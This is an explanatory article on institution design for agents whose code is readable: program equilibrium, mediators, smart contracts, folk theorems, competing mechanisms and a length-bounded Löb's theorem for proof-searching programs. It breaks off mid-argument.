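# Institution design for agents that submit their source code to a shared mechanism

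## What does it mean to submit source code to a shared mechanism?

Some agents are programs whose code other parties can read before dealing with them. Some institutions are also programs, such as automated auctions, mediators that act for anyone who signs up, and contracts stored on a blockchain. Institution design for such agents combines game theory and computer science. It is the study of what rules can achieve when everyone can read them in advance, and especially of whether agents with partly opposed interests can use that openness to cooperate.

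The theory goes back to 2004, when the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program reads the others before it acts. In 2010, Kalai and colleagues published a similar model for commitments, such as legal contracts, between human institutions. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, called the field open-source game theory. The field uses "program" broadly, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, include model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions alongside software. Practical experience comes mostly from blockchains, which are networks of computers that jointly keep one public record and run public programs on it. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative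 AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, estimate that the incentives facing automated agents on blockchains range from several million to billions of dollars.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and commitment

The standard example of a cooperation problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below follow Critch and colleagues, with A's payoff first in each cell.

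| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the action that earns an agent the most, given what the other does. If B cooperates, A earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore A's best reply either way, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best reply to the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. It gives each agent 1, although both would prefer the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead, but the argument is the same because it depends only on the order of the four numbers.

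*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that A and B already know everything about the game, and that each does better by defecting whatever the other promises. They need commitment, a binding and visible restriction on one's own later choice, rather than better information. Not every commitment works. If A binds itself to cooperate no matter what, B defects, taking 3 and leaving A with 0. Suppose instead that A binds itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates. B then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

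A conditional commitment is hard to build. When A acts, it has to know what B will do, and B has to believe that A cannot back out. Dafoe and colleagues think that a single party can rarely make such a commitment alone, because it means binding oneself to a complex pattern of behaviour. They suggest that most conditional commitments in use take effect only once several parties consent, as legal contracts do. They also describe the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which US states are joining one at a time. Each state binds itself to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same.

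The economic historian Douglass North, in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, borrows Kenneth Shepsle's distinction between two reasons to believe that someone won't back out of a promise. The promiser may still want to keep it when the time comes, or may have no other option, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Code that runs without its author's further consent is credible for the second reason, and if the code is readable, the other side can check that the author is bound.

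Critch and colleagues argue that this much openness is less unusual than it sounds. For two players to reach a Nash equilibrium in a game they play only once, each must already have a correct belief about what the other will do. The discussion or inspection that gave them those beliefs could often have conveyed commitments too, and so led to a better outcome. This isn't always possible, because A may know from long experience that B defects and still have no access to how B decides.

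### Three arrangements

In an open-source game, each designer writes a program that receives its opponent's source code as input and returns an action. Critch and colleagues describe this as one game on top of another, in which the agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and their designers choose which agents to send. A program can base its action on anything in the other's source code, including how the other would respond to it. One very simple program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all others. There is no central party, and each designer controls one program until submitting it. Tennenholtz introduced the concept of a program equilibrium, which is a set of programs from which no designer gains by switching.

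All this requires that the code an agent submits is the code it runs. Critch and colleagues assume that it is. Sun and colleagues doubt that deployed systems will meet this requirement, because an agent would need proof that its opponent runs the parameters it reports, and owners have commercial and privacy reasons to hide those parameters. Duclaux and colleagues address this difficulty by modeling partial transparency. For example, a customer may be able to query an AI model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company made it. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. The result is the ordinary open-source game if the belief always identifies the exact program, and the plain dilemma if the belief doesn't depend on what the opponent submits.

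A mediator moves the decision to a central program. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as an extra entity that acts in the game for agents who send it a message, though any agent may choose to act independently. The message may carry information or only signal agreement to delegate. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), each player *i* picks an action *s*ᵢ and a flag *d*ᵢ, which is 1 to delegate and 0 to stay out. The mediator receives all the actions and flags and returns a final action for every player, which must be the player's own *s*ᵢ if *d*ᵢ = 0. This mediator can therefore choose actions for the delegating players in response to what the others do.

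*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace in which AI agents can trade through such a mediator. The mediator's published rule covers trades in which both parties delegate and trades in which only one does. If both delegate, the mediator executes the trade and neither can defect. If neither delegates, the trade goes ahead unenforced. Designs can differ in what the mediator does when only one party delegates. Cancelling the trade protects that party, but the agents are told that this may discourage use of the mediator. The agents need to read only the mediator's rule, not each other's code. They also choose the rule. Each agent proposes a design, and the group then holds an approval vote, in which a voter may back as many designs as it likes. If a company ran the mediator, the company would presumably choose the rule.

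Published rules can do more when the program that applies them also holds the agents' assets. Whereas a mediator controls the moves of the agents who join it, this program controls their deposits, regardless of what they later want. Suppose A and B each deposit 2 units with a program that gives a defector's deposit to the other agent and otherwise returns it. If B cooperates, A now earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, since the two forfeits cancel out. Cooperation is now A's best reply in both cases, and the same holds for B, even though neither has read the other's code. The program does have to detect who defected, which is easy only if the agents act where it can monitor them.

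### How a blockchain runs such a program in public

The main example is Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. These programs are called smart contracts, a term Nick Szabo coined in the 1990s. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page in Ethereum's developer documentation, says that a smart contract consists of code and data at a particular address, has its own balance, runs as programmed, and isn't controlled by any user. The page gives a toy example of a vending machine contract that starts with 100 cupcakes. Anyone can call its purchase function, which rejects the request if the payment is below 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake or if too few cupcakes are left. Only the account that deployed the contract can call the refill function.

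Two further pages of the documentation, *Transactions* and *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, trace the path of a request. For a cupcake it would run as follows:

1. The buyer signs a transaction, an instruction that names the contract's address, the function to run, the payment and the maximum fee. A contract never starts by itself. It runs when a transaction or another contract calls it.

2. A computer on the network checks the signature and the buyer's balance, adds the transaction to its list of pending ones (the mempool) and passes it on to other computers, which do the same. The transaction now waits in public view. Some users skip this stage and send theirs privately to specialists who assemble blocks.

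3. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one validator at random to propose the next block, a batch of transactions in a definite order. A validator is a computer whose owner has deposited 32 ETH in order to take part. It fills the block from the pending transactions, collects the tips that users attach to theirs, and runs each transaction. When it reaches the buyer's, the vending machine's code executes.

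4. Other validators run the same transactions again and vote for the block if the results hold up. A validator that proposes two blocks for the same slot, or casts contradictory votes, can lose some or all of its deposit.

5. Once validators with two-thirds of all deposits have backed the stretch of the record that contains the block, the block is final. To reverse it, an attacker would have to sacrifice at least a third of all the ETH on deposit.

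This process relies on both of Shepsle's kinds of credibility. The vending machine cannot refuse a valid purchase. The validators could cheat, but they would risk losing money. They have real discretion only over whether a transaction enters the block and in what position.

A contract's actions can depend on the contents of the transaction, its own stored data and the results of calls to other contracts. It cannot look up outside information, such as a share price or a football result, because the validators might then fail to agree on what happened. For such facts it relies on an oracle, a component that supplies outside data.

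Who can change the rules depends on the layer. A shorter page for newcomers, also titled *Introduction to smart contracts*, describes a contract's code as impossible to change once created. Any powers the code grants, such as the owner's right to refill the machine, remain in force. Contracts that guard large sums often divide control among several key-holders, and a common requirement is four signatures out of seven. The contracts run on Ethereum, whose own rules do change. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that on 26 November 2026 the core developers set 15 December as the start date for an upgrade on a test network, but had not yet set a date for the main network.

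### Two meanings of "institution"

Critch and colleagues treat an institution as an agent. Their example is a company whose bylaws another company can read, and they model it as a program with open source code that plays against other such programs. North defines institutions as the rules of the game and organizations as the players, so under his definition the company would be an organization. Dafoe and colleagues, who follow economics and political science, also use "institution" to mean the rules.

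Both uses refer to a set of rules that governs an interaction, but the designer's job differs. The designer of an agent with readable rules controls only one side, and the outcome depends on which other agent it meets. Designing a shared mechanism means writing the rules for everybody and then persuading people to join. A smart contract can be both at once. For example, a contract that works like a vending machine is a shared mechanism to its customers, but if it calls another contract to buy flour, it is an agent with readable rules to that contract.

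### How a readable institution can disappoint its designer

Rules that everyone can read can still fail. Their logic can produce an outcome nobody intended, a participant or the operator can game them, or an outsider can override them.

Critch and colleagues give an example of faulty logic. They describe a seemingly generous program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If two such programs can search through long enough proofs, they defect against each other and receive 1 each instead of 2. The code works as described, but its designer has misjudged what the rule implies when both players use it.

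Someone who sees more than the other participants, or moves before them, can game a mechanism even if its logic has no flaw. Sun and colleagues describe how a block's producer can simulate the pending transactions and insert its own just before or just after someone else's, at that person's expense. The profit available this way is called maximal extractable value (MEV). An auctioneer can also exploit seeing the bids. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so with bids of 10 and 6 the price is 6. An auctioneer who sees both bids can add a fake bid of 9 and collect 9. Participants can gain an advantage too. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which agents learned to propose contracts to each other, and one agent could end up with nearly all of the gain from cooperating.

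An override comes from outside the published rules. Ethereum's documentation page *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* presents one as a defence against an attacker who holds 51% of the deposited ETH and so could make its own version of the record the accepted one. The honest validators could keep building on the minority version and urge exchanges and applications to follow them, or they could expel the attacker and destroy its deposit. The page lists this as an advantage of the system, and against such an attacker it is one, but it also means that a contract runs as written only on the version of the record that people choose to keep. The vending machine's refill function is not an override, however much power it gives the owner, because every customer could have read it in the code before paying.

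## Which outcomes can a central program make stable?

In the simplest program equilibrium, each player submits a program that compares the two submitted texts and cooperates only if they are identical. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this program to prove that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma even when the players meet only once. *Program equilibrium* (Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) traces the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

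Suppose A and B both submit this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. The same holds for B, so neither gains by switching. A cleverer program would not help A, because B's program checks only whether the texts match, not what A's program does.

Comparing texts also avoids contradictions between conditional promises. If A promises to match B's action while B promises to do the opposite of A's, no pair of actions keeps both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other. The remedy is to make each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment rather than on the action that results from it.

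But the comparison is literal. If A's designer adds a blank line, both programs defect and each player gets 1, even though the two rules are the same. The designers therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand. They can also end up with mutual defection because two programs that always defect are an equilibrium too. Critch and colleagues report that LaVictoire and colleagues considered the exact-copy test too fragile for practical use. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer agree in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, and study programs that run the opponent's code instead of comparing it, so a blank line makes no difference. Other programs search for proofs about what the opponent will do.

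### A mediator that sees only who has delegated

With a mediator, the players don't need matching texts, because they all rely on one published rule. The standard definition comes from Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, whose work on the subject includes *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). As *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* restates it, a mediator consists of:

- a finite set of messages *M*ᵢ that each player *i* may send, and
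- for every non-empty group *C* of players, a rule **c**_C that turns the messages from that group into a probability distribution over its members' joint actions.

The group *C* contains the players who sent a message. Because the rule covers every possible group, the mediator can act differently depending on whether everybody joins. It can also coordinate its random choices, for example by tossing one coin for two players.

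A minimal mediator accepts only one message from players, "act for me". Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that it can reproduce any equilibrium supported by a mediator that accepts more messages. *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* (Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues) defines a mediated equilibrium using an enlarged game, in which each player keeps all its original actions and can also delegate to the mediator. The mediator forms a mediated equilibrium if delegation by every player is a Nash equilibrium of this enlarged game.

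Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), applies a minimal mediator to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. With the same payoffs as before, the enlarged game looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
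| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both delegate, each gets 2. If A leaves, the mediator defects for B, so A gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The game is symmetric, so B can't gain by leaving either, and joint delegation is a mediated equilibrium.

Delegating is also weakly dominant, which means that it is never worse than another action and is sometimes better. The columns show this for A:

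- If B cooperates directly, A gets 3 by delegating, 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.
- If B defects directly, A gets 1, 1 and 0.
- If B delegates, A gets 2, 1 and 0.

So A can delegate without knowing whether B will. Mutual defection outside the mediator remains a Nash equilibrium, because a player who delegates alone gains nothing, though that player also loses nothing. With the exact-copy program, by contrast, the best text to submit depends on which text the other player submits.

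The result depends on what the mediator does for a lone delegator. If it cooperated in that case, A could leave, defect and get a payoff of 3. Defecting instead protects the player who joined and punishes the one who left. In many other games, a mediator can punish an absent player only by lowering the delegators' own payoffs.

*Group Dominant Strategies*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, looks for solutions that no group of players could improve on for all its members, whatever everyone else does. Joint delegation is such a solution in the table above. But the paper shows that the Prisoner's Dilemma is essentially the only game in which a mediator can achieve this by seeing only who has delegated. For other games, it uses mediators that also see what the remaining players do, as a router could if it carried everyone's messages.

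### The folk theorems

Mutual cooperation is far from the only outcome that a shared program can make stable. Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for results showing that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least its security level. A player's security level is the most it can get when all the others try to hold it down:

*v*ᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over *i*'s own strategies of *u*ᵢ)

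Here *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B hurts A most by defecting, and A's best reply then earns 1, so by symmetry both security levels are 1.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibrium with any number of players. It covers every outcome that the players could produce by randomizing independently and that gives each player *i* a payoff of at least *v*ᵢ. The proof extends the exact-copy program. All players submit the same text, which lists each player's part in the agreed outcome. It also lists what the others must do to keep *i*'s payoff to at most *v*ᵢ if *i* deviates. Each program compares the other texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome. If player *i*'s text differs, it plays its part in punishing *i*. The deviator then gets at most *v*ᵢ, which is no more than the agreement would have given.

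Having to randomize independently can lower players' payoffs in games where they would like to take turns. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two players can each fight for a prize or relinquish it. A player who fights alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both relinquish, each gets 0. A shared coin toss to decide who fights would give each player 5 on average. If instead each player fights independently with probability *p*, each expects 2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 3⅛ at *p* = 5/8.

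Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem that includes the coin toss for two players, and they say the technique extends to more. No trusted party has to toss the coin. Each player names an agreement and submits a random number between 0 and 1. If the agreements are the same, the mechanism adds the two numbers, drops the whole-number part (so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3), and uses the result to select the outcome. If one player's number is uniformly random, so is the result, whatever number the other submits. If the agreements differ, each player falls back on an action that holds the other to its security level.

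In this procedure, B could pick the winner if it could read A's number before choosing its own. For a similar lottery, Kalai and colleagues suggest sealed envelopes or a cryptographic substitute. A shared mechanism may therefore need to keep some submissions hidden until everyone has committed, even if it publishes all its rules.

Both theorems assume that commitments are binding, that players deviate one at a time, and that every player knows all the payoffs. Kalai and colleagues also show that participation can be voluntary. In their model, a player can decline to commit and choose an action in the original game, and the other player's commitment cannot depend on which action that player chooses.

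A central program can make fewer outcomes stable when players have private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) also requires incentive compatibility, meaning that no player gains by acting as if its private information were different. In some trading problems, no efficient outcome meets this requirement. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which players can reach efficient outcomes if their commitments can disclose private information conditionally, but not if they can only disclose it unconditionally.

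### When the best outcome needs a payment

The outcome with the highest total payoff may leave a player below their security level, in which case a mediator cannot sustain it. Davis and colleagues study this in games where each player chooses a machine for their job and tries to keep the job's delay low.

In one example, a mediator greatly reduces the total cost. Ten equal jobs choose between two machines. The left machine always costs a job slightly more than 1. The right machine costs each job 1 if all ten use it and nothing otherwise. The right machine is better for each job whatever the others do, so without a mediator all ten use it, at a total cost of 10. If all ten delegate, the mediator can send one at random to the left machine and the rest to the right, which lowers the total to just over 1. If one job doesn't delegate, the mediator sends the other nine to the right machine, and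 that job's cost is at least 1 instead of an expected 0.1 or so.

Jobs of different sizes are harder. Suppose there are two, of sizes 1 and 2.41. The delay on the fast machine equals the total size of the jobs on it, and the slow machine takes 3.83 times as long. If the jobs share the fast machine, each has a delay of 3.41. Moving the small job to the slow machine would be better overall, because its delay would rise only to 3.83 while the large job's would fall to 2.41. But the small job would refuse, since it can guarantee itself a delay of at most 3.41 by choosing the fast machine. The mediator could compensate it by occasionally sending the large job to the slow machine instead, but when delays are weighted by job size, as Davis and colleagues do, the added delay cancels the gain. Even with the best mediator, the total weighted delay is about 21% above the lowest possible. Davis and colleagues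 prove that this is the worst case for two jobs and two machines whose delay is proportional to load.

A payment would solve the problem. If the large job pays the small one between 0.42 and 0.99 (in units of delay) to use the slow machine, both do better than they would by sharing. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. A mediator proposes a strategy for each player and a set of payments between players, and each player accepts or declines the whole package. In any finite game, such a mediator can support any combination of strategies whose total payoff is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium. The payments sum to zero, so the scheme needs no outside subsidy.

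The condition now applies to the total payoff instead of to each player's payoff before transfers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium has a total of 2, and no combination of actions has a lower one. Even the outcome in which A exploits B qualifies, as long as A passes at least 1 of its 3 units to B. The package has to bind both the payments and the actions because otherwise, as Liu and colleagues point out, a player could use payments to keep the others to their strategies while abandoning its own.

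A promise of payment can also steer players without anyone collecting it. In another example from Tennenholtz, two players choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A player alone on the fast one gets 6 and a player alone on the slow one gets 4, but if they share a provider, each gets half its payoff. A mediator promises to pay player 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and to pay player 2 10 if both choose the slow one. Player 1 now does best on the fast provider whatever player 2 does, and player 2 does best on the slow one whatever player 1 does. They never share, so the mediator pays nothing. A mediator can avoid paying only if the intended outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, so it couldn't produce mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma without paying. The mediator's choice of promises also determines which player gets 6.

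### The lopsided mediator

Since so many outcomes can be stable, whoever writes the rule has a lot of power over how the gains are divided. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, under the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues, any pair of average payoffs in the region with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5) can be stable.

A small change to the mediator produces the corner that is best for A. The mediator still defects for a lone delegator. If both delegate, it tosses a coin. On heads, it defects for A and cooperates for B, and on tails it cooperates for both. The average payoffs are:

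- A: ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5
- B: ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1

B gets 1, the same as under mutual defection. A takes the entire gain from cooperation, and the total payoff is 3.5 instead of 4. Joint delegation is still an equilibrium, because B would also get 1 by leaving and defecting.

B has no positive reason to join this mediator, but the operator can easily give it one. If the mediator exploits B with probability *q*, A gets 2 + *q* and B gets 2 − 2*q*. With *q* = 0.49, A gets 2.49 and B gets 1.02, so each now strictly prefers joint delegation to leaving. Delegating is weakly dominant for both, as it was under the equal rule. Everyone's willingness to join a mediator is therefore no evidence that it is fair.

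Requiring efficiency in the usual sense doesn't rule out the lopsided outcome either. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. The lopsided outcome meets this standard because any change that helps B hurts A. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) proves that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency. This excludes mutual defection, but an efficient protocol could still give B 1.02.

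Requiring the rule to treat A and B alike excludes the biased coin, but still allows a mediator that picks one player at random and exploits that player, which gives each an average of 1.5. If the rule must also produce the highest possible total, only mutual cooperation remains. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that symmetric games always have a mediated equilibrium with the highest total. Equal treatment gives less guidance when the players differ, as the two jobs do. Any payment between 0.42 and 0.99 benefits both, and the theorems give no basis for choosing among them. Kalai and colleagues suggest designing sets of commitments that support only efficient outcomes, or only "fair" ones, but someone still has to define fairness.

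### Rival mechanisms

B does worse by switching alone to a competing mediator that uses the equal rule. If A stays with the lopsided mediator, each mediator has only one delegator and defects, so B gets 1 instead of 1.02. It is an equilibrium for both players to use the lopsided mediator, and also for both to use the equal one. B benefits from the competition only if A moves too, and A prefers to stay.

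The mediators could instead take each other's rules into account. Economists study this as competing mechanisms. Several designers, called principals, each publish a mechanism, and participants, called agents, then send messages to the mechanisms. Readable rules can restrict competition. Suppose two shops both charge the monopoly price and promise to match any lower price. A shop that cuts its price wins no customers, because the other's price falls automatically. Kalai and colleagues note that earlier work showed such promises can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

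Price matching also shows why the revelation principle, a standard tool of mechanism design, fails when there are rival designers. With a single designer, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also come from a direct one, in which participants report their private information, such as how much they value an item in an auction, and have no reason to lie. The designer can therefore ignore all other formats. With rival designers, participants also know what the other mechanisms offer. A shop that asks customers only how much they value an item doesn't learn the price next door, so it cannot match that price.

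Asking about the rival mechanism too is the obvious repair, but it can create an infinite regress, because the rival's rule may depend on this one, which may depend on the rival's, and so on. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, observe that several models avoid this regress by restricting which contracts the players may use. Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, instead use a method from mathematical logic. They require each contract to be a finite text in a formal language and give each text a unique whole number, its Gödel code. A contract is then a function of the other contracts' numbers, so it can refer to them without containing copies of them, much as the exact-copy program reads its opponent as a file.

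If the players know each other's payoffs, this again leads to a folk theorem. With private information, Peters and Szentes find that the contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central designer could, so having one shared mechanism is an advantage in that setting.

Yamashita (2010), in *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents*, avoids the regress by having each principal commit to do whatever a majority of the agents recommend. If one principal changes its mechanism, the agents can recommend that the others punish it. With at least three agents, no single agent can change the result by sending a different message when the others agree. Yamashita proves that an outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if it is incentive compatible and gives each principal at least a certain threshold payoff. Peters and Troncoso Valverde, in *A Folk Theorem for Competing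 Mechanisms*, show that such systems can support every outcome that a single central designer could. They add that some of these outcomes look collusive.

These results are less reliable when each agent can deal with only one principal. *Competing Mechanisms and Folk Theorems*, by Attar, Campioni and colleagues, gives an example with this restriction in which a principal's equilibrium payoff is below its security level, calculated over all the principals' decisions. The security level is the usual threshold, so that threshold is no longer a reliable lower bound. The same restriction applies when mediators compete in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player has only one move to hand over.

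## Why do programs that give the benefit of the doubt end up defecting?

The exact-copy program compares texts, whereas the programs that Critch and colleagues study search for a mathematical proof of what the opponent will do. These programs also need a default action for when they find no proof. Surprisingly, if the searches are long enough, a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect ends up defecting against its own copy, while one that defects unless it proves that its opponent will cooperate ends up cooperating with its copy.

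### Searching for proofs

A formal proof is a text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The programs use proofs in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, or in an extension of it. These systems can express statements about programs in any programming language, because numbers can encode both a program's code and what it does.

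Each program has a search limit of *k* characters. To test a claim, it tries every text up to that length:

```
search(k, claim):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text is a valid proof of the claim:
            return "found"
    return "not found"
```

CUPOD, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt:

```
CUPOD(k), playing against X:
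    if search(k, "X defects against CUPOD(k)") = "found":
        defect
    else:
        cooperate
```

DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", has the opposite default:

```
DUPOC(k), playing against X:
    if search(k, "X cooperates with DUPOC(k)") = "found":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The proof-length limit *k* can change the outcome. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates and gets 0 if *k* is 10, because no proof that its opponent defects is short enough. If *k* is a billion, CUPOD finds a proof, defects and gets 1. Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write that proof out by hand.

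Each program comes with a guarantee, provided that the proof system is sound, which means that it proves only true statements.

- **CUPOD never exploits its opponent.** If CUPOD defects, it has found a proof that the opponent defects. The system is sound, so the opponent really does defect.
- **No opponent can exploit DUPOC.** If DUPOC cooperates, it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent really does cooperate.

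CUPOD looks like the nicer program, and many readers of the paper expected it to reach mutual cooperation more easily.

### Three tempting arguments

When CUPOD plays against its own copy with *k* equal to a trillion, each copy searches for a proof that the other defects. Since both run the same code, CUPOD defects only if it first finds a proof that CUPOD defects. Critch and colleagues describe three common ways of reasoning about this circularity, all of which lead to the prediction that the search will find nothing and both copies will cooperate.

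- **Reduce it to a smaller case.** In a game with several rounds, one can often work backwards from the last. This game has only one round, and what CUPOD(*k*) does depends on CUPOD(*k*) itself, not on a version with a smaller limit. The question looks intractable. If it is too hard for any short proof to settle, the search fails and CUPOD cooperates.
- **Look for a consistent answer.** Both answers seem consistent. Perhaps CUPOD defects because a proof of its defection exists, or perhaps it cooperates because none does. But the program is deterministic and always halts, so only one answer is right. Without a short proof of defection, that answer is cooperation.
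- **Unroll the circle.** To prove that A defects, one would have to prove that A finds a proof that B defects. That would require a proof that B finds a proof that A defects, and so on. The full proof would be infinitely long, so it could not fit within any limit.

The same reasoning predicts that two DUPOCs will defect. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the program would defect, mostly because of the infinite regress. The poll shows how misleading the intuition is, though it was informal and people in the same group influenced each other.

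For large *k*, the prediction is wrong in both cases. Both arguments assume that no short proof exists, but the regress shows only that a proof can't follow the programs' reasoning about each other step by step. A short proof can still exist if it takes another route, and Löb's theorem (1955) provides such a route.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

The logician Martin Löb proved that if a proof system proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it also proves S. This is surprising because, when the system is sound, the conditional is true for every statement, yet the system can prove it only for statements it can already prove.

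When the statement is a contradiction, "if this statement is provable, it is true" means that the system never proves a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove the contradiction. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Levine also explains how Barász, Christiano and colleagues used Löb's theorem to prove that FairBot, a version of DUPOC with no limit on its proof search, cooperates with itself. No real computer can search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch (2016) developed a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof length. Critch and colleagues use the following form of it.

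Let *p*[*k*] be a statement about a number *k*. Let *f* be an increasing computable function that eventually exceeds some fixed multiple of log *k*. Suppose that, for some number *k*₁, the proof system proves:

*for every k > k₁, if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true.*

Then there is a number *k*₂ for which the system also proves:

*for every k > k₂, p[k] is true.*

The paper assumes four things about the proof system:

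- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number *k* in roughly log *k* characters, as decimal notation does.
- It allows abbreviations inside proofs.
- It can check its own proofs cheaply. For any proof of *n* characters, there is another proof, at most a constant times *n* characters long, which verifies the first.

To apply the theorem to CUPOD, let *p*[*k*] be the statement "CUPOD(*k*) defects against CUPOD(*k*)".

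1. Suppose *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* characters.
2. CUPOD(*k*) tries every text of that length, so it finds a proof that its opponent defects.
3. Its code then makes it defect, so *p*[*k*] is true.
4. The proof system can reproduce steps 1 to 3, because they rely only on the program's code. It therefore proves that, for every *k* > 0, if *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*[*k*] is true.
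5. This is the condition in the theorem, with *f*(*k*) = *k* and *k*₁ = 0.
6. The theorem now says that, above some *k*₂, the system proves *p*[*k*]. The system is sound, so CUPOD(*k*) does defect against its copy.

Both copies defect, and each gets 1. For two DUPOCs, the same six steps with "cooperates" in place of "defects" throughout lead to mutual cooperation, and each gets 2.

CUPOD defects only if it finds a proof, so the proof must also fit within the search limit. It fits because a single proof covers every *k* above *k*₂, and applying it to a particular *k* adds only about as many characters as it takes to write *k* down. The proof's length therefore grows with log *k*, while the limit grows with *k*.

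The theorem doesn't also show that CUPOD cooperates with itself, because the argument would fail at step 3. CUPOD never looks for a proof of cooperation. It cooperates only when it fails to find a proof of defection, so a proof that it cooperates has no effect on it. A proof can be self-fulfilling only if finding it triggers the action it predicts. CUPOD defects when it finds the proof it is looking for, whereas DUPOC cooperates.

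CUPOD's generous default leads to mutual defection. When the limit is too small for any proof, two CUPODs cooperate and get 2 each. When they have enough computing power to examine each other properly, they both defect and get only 1 each. A designer facing CUPOD would do better to submit a program that always cooperates, which would get 2 because CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates.

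Two DUPOCs, by contrast, are in a program equilibrium. A designer who replaces one of them could gain only by exploiting the other, and a DUPOC can't be exploited. The designers also don't have to agree on the exact source code, because the proof is about what the programs do.

Levine lists how large *k* has to be as an open problem, and proposes starting with two specific programs in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest *k* at which they cooperate. Critch and colleagues had already asked for a general method of tracking proof lengths and for software that would report the length needed in any given match.

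Duclaux and colleagues strengthened the case for the theorem by building a concrete proof system and checking the results for it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Instead of assuming that the system can check its own proofs efficiently, they proved that the work required is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the proof. This bound is weaker than the original assumption but still sufficient for the theorem. Proving it took about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines.

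### The sentence behind the proof

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. For two DUPOCs, call the sentence Ψ:

*If Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate.*

A standard result in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists. Leaving the length limits aside, the argument runs as follows.

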